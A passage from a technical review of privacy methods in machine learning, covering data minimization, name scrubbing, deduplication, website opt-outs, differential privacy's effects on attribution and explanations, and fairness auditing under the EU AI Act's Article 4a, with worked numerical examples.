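In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) let an algorithm delete individual entries, so it could keep one customer's age and another's income. On a bank's marketing data, a model lost only 2% accuracy when the algorithm kept 18.75% of the entries. The researchers then ran the algorithm five times, keeping a quarter of the entries each time. No two runs shared more than 25.5% of their data. If the researchers measured overlap as a share of the entries kept, random selection would produce about the same figure. Many different quarters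 of the data were therefore sufficient, so a legal rule to keep only "necessary" data does not determine which quarter to keep.

Ganesh and colleagues also warn that minimization tends to remove data that resemble the majority's, because they are redundant, which leaves minorities more exposed. They did not measure privacy by group, so this too is a prediction. If they are right, minimization has the opposite effect to DP, which protects unusual records but weakens what the model learns from them.

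Deleting records at random removes the same share from every group on average, but it can eliminate rare content entirely. If a developer keeps a random 10% of the records, a custom mentioned in 10,000 of the original records will still appear in about 1,000, while a custom mentioned in only 12 has a 28% chance of disappearing.

### Fewer fields

Bias can survive the deletion of a field such as ethnicity because the remaining fields can stand in for it. Suppose a lender has 500 past applicants from group A and 500 from group B, all equally able to repay. Its staff approved 80% of group A and 40% of group B. In group A, 90% live in the north of the city, and in group B, 90% live in the south. If the lender deletes the group field and trains a model to predict approval from the district, the model can still favor group A because the district largely indicates the group.

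- The north has 450 applicants from A and 50 from B. Staff approved 360 + 20 = 380 of these 500, so the model gives every northerner a score of 76%.
- The south has 50 from A and 450 from B. Staff approved 40 + 180 = 220 of these 500, so every southerner gets 44%.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past approvals | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Average score from the model | 72.8% | 47.2% | 25.6 points |
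| Approvals if the lender accepts scores above 50% | 90% | 10% | 80 points |

Deleting the group field narrowed the gap in average scores, but the cutoff doubled the original gap in approvals. If the field had been kept, the same cutoff would have approved all of group A and none of group B, so deleting it helped a little. But without the field, an auditor could not measure the gap.

Ganesh and colleagues could partly reconstruct the data even at the highest level of deletion they tried, by filling in deleted entries using general statistics about how the fields vary together. Removing whole fields also did little to prevent an attacker from identifying people, because the remaining fields could be enough to single someone out.

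Deleting personal data can also harm the group it is meant to protect. If the normal range of a blood test differs between men and women, a model without data on patients' sex has to use a compromise range, which will better fit whichever group has more records. The remaining data may be relevant and limited, but it is no longer adequate.

### Names and identifiers in text

Personal details in free text are not in labeled fields, so a program has to find them. In *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) used such a program to replace names, places, organizations, dates, identification numbers and titles of works with generic labels. They then fine-tuned BART, a small language model, on either the original or the scrubbed text.

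| Task | Original text for training and testing | Scrubbed text for both | Original for training, scrubbed for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 85.9 | 83.7 | 81.7 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 90.4 | 88.5 | 83.8 |
| Find the answer in a passage | 74.9 | 57.7 | 60.2 |

Scrubbing both sets lowered the score by at most about two points on the first three tasks and by 17 on the last. The large drop probably came mainly from scrubbing the test passages, because a model trained on the original text did almost as badly on scrubbed passages. The answers in that task are often names or dates, which the scrubbing had removed.

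Pal and colleagues left out the fourth combination, training on scrubbed text and testing on original text, because they foresaw no real use for it. But a public chatbot trained on scrubbed web pages would be used this way, since its users type real names. The results therefore do not measure how much such a model would fail to learn about particular people and places.

The study's largest losses came from scrubbing the questions given to finished models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at tracking which of seven people held which object fell from 100% to 4.8%, but was 93% when the names stayed in. Giving everyone the same label removes the information needed to tell people apart, though this result shows a failure in reading a question rather than in learning. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, found that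 finished models did much better when each name had its own consistent code. They also cite earlier work in which a Swedish clinical model performed almost identically after researchers replaced the identifiers in its training text with pseudonyms.

Removing names can even help with truthfulness. Deußer and colleagues found that all five models they tested did at least as well on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, when codes replaced the names in the questions. But the models did far worse at answering questions from retrieved documents. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, likewise found that models predicted credit downgrades less well from anonymized financial texts, because anonymization removed informative numbers and names. These results also come from models reading anonymized text, so they are only indirect evidence about training.

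For norms, the place label may matter most. In the earlier example, 12 descriptions say that mourners in one district wear white, and 10,000 mention black. If every description names a place and a program replaces each name with the same label, 12 of the 10,012 descriptions will say "in [place], mourners wear white". The model could learn that mourners rarely wear white, but not where they do. Scrubbing therefore keeps the custom but removes its link to the community, whereas DP might prevent the model from learning the custom at all. No experiment covered here tested this.

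Unequal detection of names is better documented. *In the Name of Fairness* (2023) reports systematic bias in programs that remove names from clinical records, which leaves some demographic groups more exposed. If a program finds 95% of one group's names and 80% of another's, the second group's names are four times as likely to remain in the training data. A program could plausibly also mistake ordinary words of a dialect for names and delete them, which would remove some of that dialect from the training data, but the study's conclusions concern privacy.

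### Repeated text

A detector that finds 91% of name mentions leaves about 18 mentions of a name that appears 200 times. Those remaining mentions matter because models reproduce repeated text far more often than text that appears once. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated large amounts of text from several models and searched it for passages from the training data. On average, the models generated a passage with 10 copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one.

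They then compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters. One was trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, and the other on a version of C4 from which researchers had removed exact repetitions of at least 50 tokens. They generated a million samples from each model.

| | Ordinary C4 | Deduplicated C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Different training passages of 400 characters reproduced | 1,427,212 | 68,090 |
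| Share of all such passages | 0.14% | 0.007% |

Deduplication cut copying by a factor of 21, and according to earlier tests that Kandpal and colleagues cite, it did not make the model worse at predicting text. However, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) notes that private information, such as a bank password or medical record, can remain in the data after deduplication. Reworded copies also limit the protection, because near-duplicates add about 0.8 times as much memorization as exact copies, according to research summarized in *Merlin* (2026).

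Deduplication changes how much weight each statement gets. Suppose 900 websites carry the same article about mourners wearing black, while 12 people describe the custom of wearing white in their own words. Deduplication reduces the 900 copies to one but keeps all 12 descriptions. A rare custom can therefore gain influence, whereas it tends to lose influence under DP. But people also repeat prayers, oaths and songs word for word because these matter to them, and a model trained on one copy of each may be unable to recite them. Kandpal and colleagues note that answering factual questions without looking anything up can also depend on memorization, so deduplication does not help with every task.

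Developers of multilingual data sets have adjusted deduplication for small languages:

- *CulturaX* (2023) applied it only to languages with more than 100,000 documents, about half of its 167 languages, to avoid shrinking the smaller ones further.
- *CCNet* (2019) found a case where it helps. English boilerplate such as cookie warnings had led a program to misidentify pages in less common languages, and removing the repeated text first recovered many of them.
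- *FineWeb2* (2025) removes copies and then gives some documents extra weight again, based on how many copies they had and how good documents with that many copies tend to be. This generally improved the models.

Removing more duplicates does not always improve training data, even in English. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that after duplicates were removed across all its web crawls at once, the text kept from one 2013 crawl was worse for training than the text removed from it. These projects measured document counts or general performance, but did not test which customs or opinions the models learned.

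### Opt-outs and the Apertus models

Opt-outs let other people decide what a developer removes. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they do not want. Developers who respect this file usually check it only when they collect a page, so a later refusal does not affect copies they already have.

The developers of Apertus, a pair of open language models from Switzerland with 8 and 70 billion parameters, went further. They applied the preferences that websites stated in January 2025 to pages from earlier crawls as well, and removed personal information and toxic text (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The training data contain 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% in languages other than English.

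Apertus combines these filters with a change to training called the Goldfish loss. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict every token of a passage. The Goldfish loss skips 2% of them, chosen by a calculation on the preceding 50 tokens, so the same tokens are usually skipped each time a passage is repeated. To recite the passage, the model would have to produce tokens it wasn't trained to predict there. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this suppressed verbatim recall even for texts that appeared 128 times in training.

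The method probably protects long passages better than short personal details. If each token has a 2% chance of being skipped, a 500-token passage will almost certainly have at least one skipped token, but a 10-token phone number has an 82% chance of having none. The model can still learn a fact that several people have expressed in different words.

Apertus's developers did not train a second version that included the excluded websites, so the effect of the opt-outs on its performance cannot be measured. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) made this comparison with models of 1.5 billion parameters. Respecting the opt-outs made almost no difference to general knowledge, but performance declined in specialized fields such as biomedical research when the training data excluded major publishers.

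We would expect this pattern if many websites repeat general knowledge while a few publishers hold most of the specialized text. If a regional newspaper opted out, a model would also lose knowledge of customs described mainly in that newspaper, and might lose the newspaper's political outlook. The study measured knowledge, so any effect on norms or opinions is conjecture. The chat versions of Apertus are a poor test of such effects because the developers gave them separate preference training on controversial topics.

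A robots.txt file records the choice of a website's owner, who may not share the wishes of the people who wrote the pages or are described in them. A forum's owner can exclude posts by thousands of members who would have liked a model to learn their dialect, and a gossip site's owner can leave its pages open to crawlers against the wishes of the people they describe. According to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, the EDPB's opinion includes pseudonymization and an unconditional right for individuals to opt out from the start among its examples of safeguards.

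One person's opt-out can affect another person's privacy. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia text, each of them once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They then repeated the following steps:

1. Give the model 25,000 prompts and record every training address it produces.
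2. Delete those addresses from the data, as if their owners had opted out.
3. Fine-tune the original model again on what remains, and use the same prompts.

The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that had not appeared before. The prompts stopped yielding addresses only after four rounds of deletion and retraining. Models retrained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than five models retrained on the full data, so chance variation between training runs does not explain their appearance. The newly exposed addresses were already relatively easy for the first model to predict.

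Removing many addresses at once still reduces the total risk. When text was generated with more randomness, a model trained on all the addresses produced 283 of them, while one trained on half produced 57. A developer who removes everyone's addresses therefore protects people more reliably than one who removes them only on request.

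## Explaining and auditing a privately trained model

People who use a model, or whose applications it evaluates, may want to know why it gave a certain answer. Regulators and researchers may want to check whether it treats groups equally or has memorized private text. Explaining and auditing a model both usually require data about individuals, which privacy methods hide, blur or delete.

### Tracing a behavior to its training data

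Data attribution methods try to identify the training records that caused a model's behavior. A record caused a behavior if the behavior would have been less likely without it, and DP limits how much less likely. Ignoring δ, the two inequalities that limited the success of a poisoning attack apply to any record, and together they imply that one record can raise the probability of a behavior by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). For k records, group privacy replaces ε with kε. The table shows this maximum increase in percentage points.

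| Records removed together | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 46.2 | 76.2 |
| 10 | 46.2 | 99.99 | nearly 100 |
| 100 | 99.99 | nearly 100 | nearly 100 |

At ε = 0.1, one record has so little effect that there is hardly anything to trace, but a hundred records together can determine the behavior. At ε = 2, the value for VaultGemma, the definition alone would still allow a single sequence a large effect. DP-SGD allows much less. With sampling rate q, T steps and noise multiplier σ, one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most about

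½ · q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

which is 2.3 percentage points for VaultGemma's settings. To detect an effect that small on a behavior that half of all trained models show, a researcher would have to train about 3,600 models with the sequence and 3,600 without it.

Attribution methods that need less compute work from a single trained model, for instance by comparing the gradient of each training record with the gradient of the output. They always rank some record first, but in a privately trained model that record probably resembles the output without having caused it. If VaultGemma writes that mourners wear black, such a method might rank a web page about funerals first, but deleting that page and retraining would almost certainly not change the answer.

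An auditor can still investigate whether a behavior came from a large group of records, such as those in one language, on one topic or from one large website. If 10,000 pages mention black mourning clothes, removing all of them could change the answer, and the definition of DP doesn't prevent a researcher from discovering this. Suriyakumar and colleagues made this kind of group comparison in their hospital study when they estimated how much Black and white patients' records influenced predictions.

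Attribution also uses the private data again, so the model's privacy guarantee does not cover the attribution results. Naming the record behind an answer reveals that the record was in the training data, which DP is meant to hide.

### Explanations of images and hospital records

Other explanations show which parts of an input influenced the model's answer. An early experiment with private training suggests that these explanations can deteriorate even when accuracy stays fairly high. *Interpretable and Differentially Private Predictions* (Harder, Bauer and Park, 2019) describes a classifier that people can inspect directly. It gives each class, such as "coat", a set of filters. Each filter assigns a positive or negative weight to every pixel, so a researcher can display it as a picture. The filter that responds most strongly to an image usually determines almost all of the class's score.

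On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small photographs of clothes, this classifier matched the 87% accuracy of a conventional neural network without DP. Its filters looked like simple prototypes of the clothes. Some of the sandal filters distinguished between types of heel.

Private training made the filters harder to recognize, and so did the random mixing of pixels that Harder and colleagues used to improve accuracy. With one weight per pixel in each filter, the noise led to very low accuracy, so they combined the 784 pixel values of each image into 300 random mixtures and trained one weight per mixture instead. With 30 filters for each of ten classes, this cut the number of weights from about 235,000 to 90,000. But each filter was then a sum of 300 random patterns, which rarely looks like a recognizable object such as a coat.

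Among the three private settings compared, the one with ε = 2 and the random mixtures produced the least recognizable filters. Removing the mixtures and relaxing privacy to ε = 5.2 gradually made the filters clearer. A developer who chose the settings by accuracy alone would therefore have picked the version that was hardest to explain. Explanations of conventional networks trained with DP-SGD at similar values of ε were also hard to connect to the image.

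The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ε, because the model with weaker privacy trained for 60 epochs with batches of 1,500 images, while the others trained for 20 epochs with batches of 500. The longer training may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also judged the explanations by looking at a few images and did not test whether people could use them.

The second experiment used 100,140 hospital records with 62 measurements each. A classifier predicted which of the four most common combinations of hypertension, diabetes and fatty liver each patient had. It was 82.8% accurate without DP, 82.0% at ε ≈ 1.5 and 79.8% at ε ≈ 0.2. At ε ≈ 1.5, its explanations mostly agreed with those of the ordinary models and gave most of the weight to a few measurements. Below ε = 0.1, they spread the weight over many more. Noise gives even irrelevant measurements some weight, so a doctor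 reading such an explanation could not tell which measurements had affected the prediction.

In *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020) explained privately trained neural networks for classifying film reviews and recognizing facial expressions. The networks' accuracy varied widely.

| Task | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 | ε = 10 | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 52% | 74% | 81% | 83.6% |
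| Facial expressions | 51% | 62% | 80% | 84.3% |

For the film reviews, the explanations differed from those of the ordinary model much more at ε = 0.5 than at ε = 10. All the networks wrongly classified one face image as happy. At ε = 0.5, the pixels that influenced this classification were scattered randomly over the image, while at higher ε the pixels around the lips began to influence it.

The explanation at ε = 0.5 may still have been accurate. The model classified positive and negative reviews with 52% accuracy, barely better than chance, and an accurate explanation of a nearly random model should look random. Patel and colleagues did not compare it with an equally weak model trained without DP, so the result does not separate the effect of private training from the effect of low accuracy. The hospital experiment is better evidence that private training itself affects explanations,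 because accuracy fell much less there.

These experiments explain small classifiers through their inputs. For language models, researchers also look for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to concepts. Google has released VaultGemma's parameters, so anyone can examine its features on public text without using any privacy budget. Comparing them with the features of an equally capable ordinary model could show whether private training removes features for rare concepts or makes all features less distinct. Researchers often interpret a feature by finding the passages that activate it most, and for VaultGemma they would have to use public passages instead of the training text.

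### What a private explanation costs

Many methods explain one decision by approximating the model near a single input:

1. Take the input, such as a loan application.
2. Collect other records, often from the training data, and the model's answers to them.
3. Fit a linear formula to these answers, giving more weight to records that resemble the application.
4. Report how much weight the formula gives to income, debts and so on.

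The fewer records resemble the application, the more each one affects the formula. If only one does, its effect is large, and an attacker may be able to infer that it was in the data. The survey by Ferry and colleagues cites evidence that outliers and hard-to-classify members of minority groups face a higher risk of this than the majority. One reason is that explanations that show example records are more likely to include theirs.

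An explanation adds no privacy cost if the model was trained with DP and the method uses only the model, the input and public data. If it consults private records again, it needs its own privacy budget. Patel and colleagues provide this protection by adding noise to each step of fitting the formula. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error of their basic method is at most proportional to

√n/(mε),

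where n is the number of features and m the number of records. With 8.8 million film reviews described by 500 words, the method worked well at ε = 0.1. On average, its five most influential words for a review included 3.9 of the five chosen by LIME, a popular method without privacy protection.

However, each explanation uses more of the privacy budget. In one test on census data, Patel and colleagues used ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁷ per explanation and answered 1,500 requests from each third of the data. If every request used its full share, adding the ε values would give a total of 15 for each third, while a tighter theorem gives about 2.2. The δ values would add up to 0.00015, which is about 75 times one divided by the number of records in each third. The usual advice is to keep δ well below one divided by the number of records.

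An adaptive version uses less of the privacy budget by reusing earlier explanations. If a new application closely resembles one it has already explained, it returns the old explanation without using any of the budget. Otherwise, it builds a new explanation starting from an old one. It used most of its budget on about the first 100 requests. After 4,500 requests, the researchers used the accumulated explanations to answer another 4,500 without consulting the private data, although these answers were less accurate.

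The savings in privacy budget were smaller when requests came from sparse regions of the data. An explanation for someone unlike previous applicants therefore uses more of the budget, and if the budget has run out, that person receives an explanation based on people who differ from them. Models trained with strong privacy also required more budget for an equally good explanation, because their outputs changed more erratically with small changes to the input.

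### What different audits need

An audit usually requires more than access to the model's answers, and the missing material depends on the question.

| Question | What the auditor needs | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model make more errors for some groups? | Group labels and correct answers for test cases | The developer may have deleted the labels or never collected them |
| Has it memorized private text? | The training corpus, including the number of copies | The corpus is confidential |
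| Did someone poison a federated model? | Individual updates | Secure aggregation hides them |
| Does the stated ε hold? | The training code and its random choices, or records planted before training | Outsiders see only the finished model |

Diwan and colleagues could not tell whether VaultGemma had memorized the real contact details it produced, because they did not have the training corpus. Many organizations build email addresses from employees' first and last names. A model that has learned this pattern can combine a common name with a known organization and produce a real address it has never seen. An auditor with the corpus could search for the address and count its copies. Counting copies of the Pile passages that VaultGemma completed would also show whether the privacy guarantee should have protected them.

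An auditor who takes part before training can avoid some of these problems. Suppose a developer claims ε = 2 for each record. The auditor writes 2,000 random strings, and the developer adds half of them, chosen at random, to the training data. After training, the auditor sets a probability cutoff that 10 of the 1,000 unused strings exceed, then flags every string above it. If the guarantee holds, the auditor should on average flag at most about 74 of the 1,000 strings used in training. If the auditor flags 300, the code probably contains an error. A low number would not prove that the guarantee holds, because a better test might flag more.

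In federated learning, secure aggregation can hide the evidence of an attack. In a simplified version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose phones A, B and C have updates of 0.2, 0.3 and −5, and C's is malicious. A and B share the number 7, A and C share 4, and B and C share 9.

| Phone | Update | Numbers added or subtracted | Sent to the server |
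|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | +7 + 4 | 11.2 |
| B | 0.3 | −7 + 9 | 2.3 |
| C | −5 | −4 − 9 | −18 |
| Sum | −4.5 | 0 | −4.5 |

The server learns the correct sum but not each phone's contribution. Real systems use arithmetic in which each masked number is equally likely to take any value, so C's masked number would not stand out as it does here. Clipping every update to length 1 would limit the damage, but the phones must clip their updates before adding the masks, and a malicious phone can skip that step.

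The server could run secure aggregation separately for each region or language and compare the sums. This would show whether one group's phones push the model in an unusual direction, but not whether their users are attacking the model or writing in a dialect.

### Sensitive data and the EU AI Act

Fairness audits also face a legal obstacle, because the group labels they need are often sensitive. The GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. In the earlier lender example, deleting the group field left an 80-point gap in approvals that nobody could measure without that field.

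Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it with a broader Article 4a, which has been in force since July 27, 2026.

Article 4a keeps the original permission for providers of high-risk systems. It extends the permission to deployers, meaning organizations that use such systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. A company that offers a general chatbot can therefore rely on it too, if the possible bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. In every case the processing must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

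- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- Technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymization, protect the data.
- Only authorized people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organization documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
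- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

The permission took effect before the duties it supports. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 for systems connected with products covered by Annex I. Article 4a states that it creates no obligation to look for bias in other systems. It also does not give outside auditors a right to the data.

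Correcting bias is a permitted purpose, so a European developer might be able to use ethnicity labels for the group-specific clipping of Xu and colleagues. But the developer would have to show that methods without labels, such as the uniform scaling of Esipova and colleagues, were not good enough.

Privacy advocates objected to the wider scope. CCBE (2026), which represents European bar associations, warned that the proposal could expand the use of sensitive data without adequate necessity tests, proportionality obligations or independent oversight. It asked legislators to restore the strict necessity test from the original Article 10(5), and the final text includes that test.

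The EU's data protection authorities took a middle position in a joint opinion of January 20, 2026, which Pingen describes in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they acknowledged undetected bias is itself a risk. But they wanted to limit the processing to narrowly defined situations in which the harm from bias is demonstrably serious, according to CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate*. The final wording requires that the bias be likely to cause certain kinds of harm but does not require proof that the harm is serious.

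The equality argument for the change is that a company can't correct discrimination it can't measure. The regulation gives the example of scoring tools for public permits and licenses, which can shut certain groups out of public services without being classed as high-risk. Even so, the European Disability Forum, which represents people at risk of discrimination, describes the change as problematic in its *Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026). One concern is that the same list of disabled applicants can be used to detect discrimination or to commit it, and the safeguards reduce that risk only if someone enforces them.

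Two of the conditions also make independent audits harder. If no other party may access the data, a company apparently cannot give it to an outside auditor, although lawyers may disagree about whether a contractor working on the company's behalf counts as another party. Once the company has deleted the data, nobody can repeat the measurement or reuse the data to check whether the bias returned after the next round of training.

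### Auditing without handing over the data

Several arrangements could let auditors get answers without receiving the underlying records. They differ in whom the auditor has to trust.

| Arrangement | How it works | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Secure environment | The auditor runs tests on a protected computer and takes away only approved results | Whoever controls the computer and approves the results |
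| Trusted third party | An independent body holds the sensitive data and reports its findings | The independent body |
| Cryptographic proof | The developer proves that it carried out a stated calculation without revealing the data | Whoever supplied the data |
| Statistics with DP | The data holder publishes results with added noise | Whoever calculates the results and adds the noise |

A secure environment would suit the VaultGemma question best. Diwan and colleagues could submit the roughly 1,100 passages that the model completed, and a program could report how many of them have at least 13 copies in Google's data, enough that the group privacy formula gives no limit. Reporting on each passage separately would be riskier, because an auditor who asked about one person's email address would learn whether it was in the training data. The environment therefore needs rules about which results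 may leave it, but those rules can also prevent an auditor from publishing proof of a leak.

A trusted third party is more useful for checking fairness. A statistics office that already holds ethnicity data could receive a bank's decisions, match them to its records and report the gap in approvals between ethnic groups. The bank would never see anyone's ethnicity, so the ban on sharing sensitive data would be less of an obstacle. The office would still need its own legal basis for matching the records. It would also learn who had applied for a loan, and a breach of its records could expose data from many companies at once.

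Cryptographic proofs need no such central store. A developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the data and the model without revealing them, and can then prove that a reported gap follows from them. In federated learning, each phone could prove that it had clipped its update. This would stop the malicious phone in the earlier example from sending −5, but a poisoned update of length 1 would still pass. A proof also cannot show that the data are genuine or complete, so a developer who removed the most unfavorable cases before making the commitment could produce a valid proof of a misleading result. Proving how a language model was trained would take far more computation than proving a few sums about a small classifier.

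### Publishing a gap between groups with noise

Even a correct audit result can reveal information about individuals. If a bank reports the exact number of errors its model made for a group of 50 people before and after one person leaves, the difference shows whether the model made an error on that person. Adding DP noise to the published counts prevents this.

Suppose an audit measures how often a bank wrongly rejects qualified applicants. The true rates are 10% in one group and 20% in another, so the gap is 10 percentage points. Both groups have n qualified applicants, and the group sizes are public. Each applicant can change only one of the two error counts, and by at most 1. The usual Laplace noise then has a standard deviation of √2/ε people for each count. For the gap between the two rates, this gives

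standard deviation from noise = 2/(nε).

The gap also has ordinary sampling error, because a different set of applicants would have produced a somewhat different gap. The standard deviation of this error is 0.5/√n here. The table combines the two sources of error, in percentage points.

| Published result | Two groups of 10,000 | Two groups of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Without privacy noise | 0.50 | 7.1 |
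| ε = 1 | 0.50 | 8.1 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.54 | 40.6 |
| One of 20 results that share a total ε of 1 | 0.64 | 80.3 |

The privacy noise hardly matters for the large groups, and the audit clearly shows the 10-point gap in every row. For the small groups, the audit cannot establish the gap even without the noise, because 50 applicants are too few. Noise at ε = 1 makes the estimate only slightly less reliable, but at ε = 0.1 the published gap would favor the wrong group nearly four times in ten.

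The last row is the most realistic, since auditors usually want several measures of error for many combinations of sex, age and ethnicity. An auditor interested in a small group should therefore choose one or two measures in advance and use the whole budget on them. Publishing the noise level with the result also helps, because readers can then see that a reported gap of 3 points with a standard deviation of 40 is not evidence of fairness.

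Noisy statistics do not remove the need for Article 4a, because someone must process the sensitive data to calculate them, but they could make the deletion rule less of a problem. Suppose the bank publishes the error counts for 50 new applicants from each group every year at ε = 1 and then deletes the applicants' data. After ten years, an auditor can add up the published counts for 500 people in each group. The noise in the gap then has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points and the sampling error 2.2, or 2.6 combined. That is precise enough to detect a 10-point gap if the bank's model and applicants have not changed much. By then, however, the bank will have been wrongly rejecting one group twice as often as the other for a decade.
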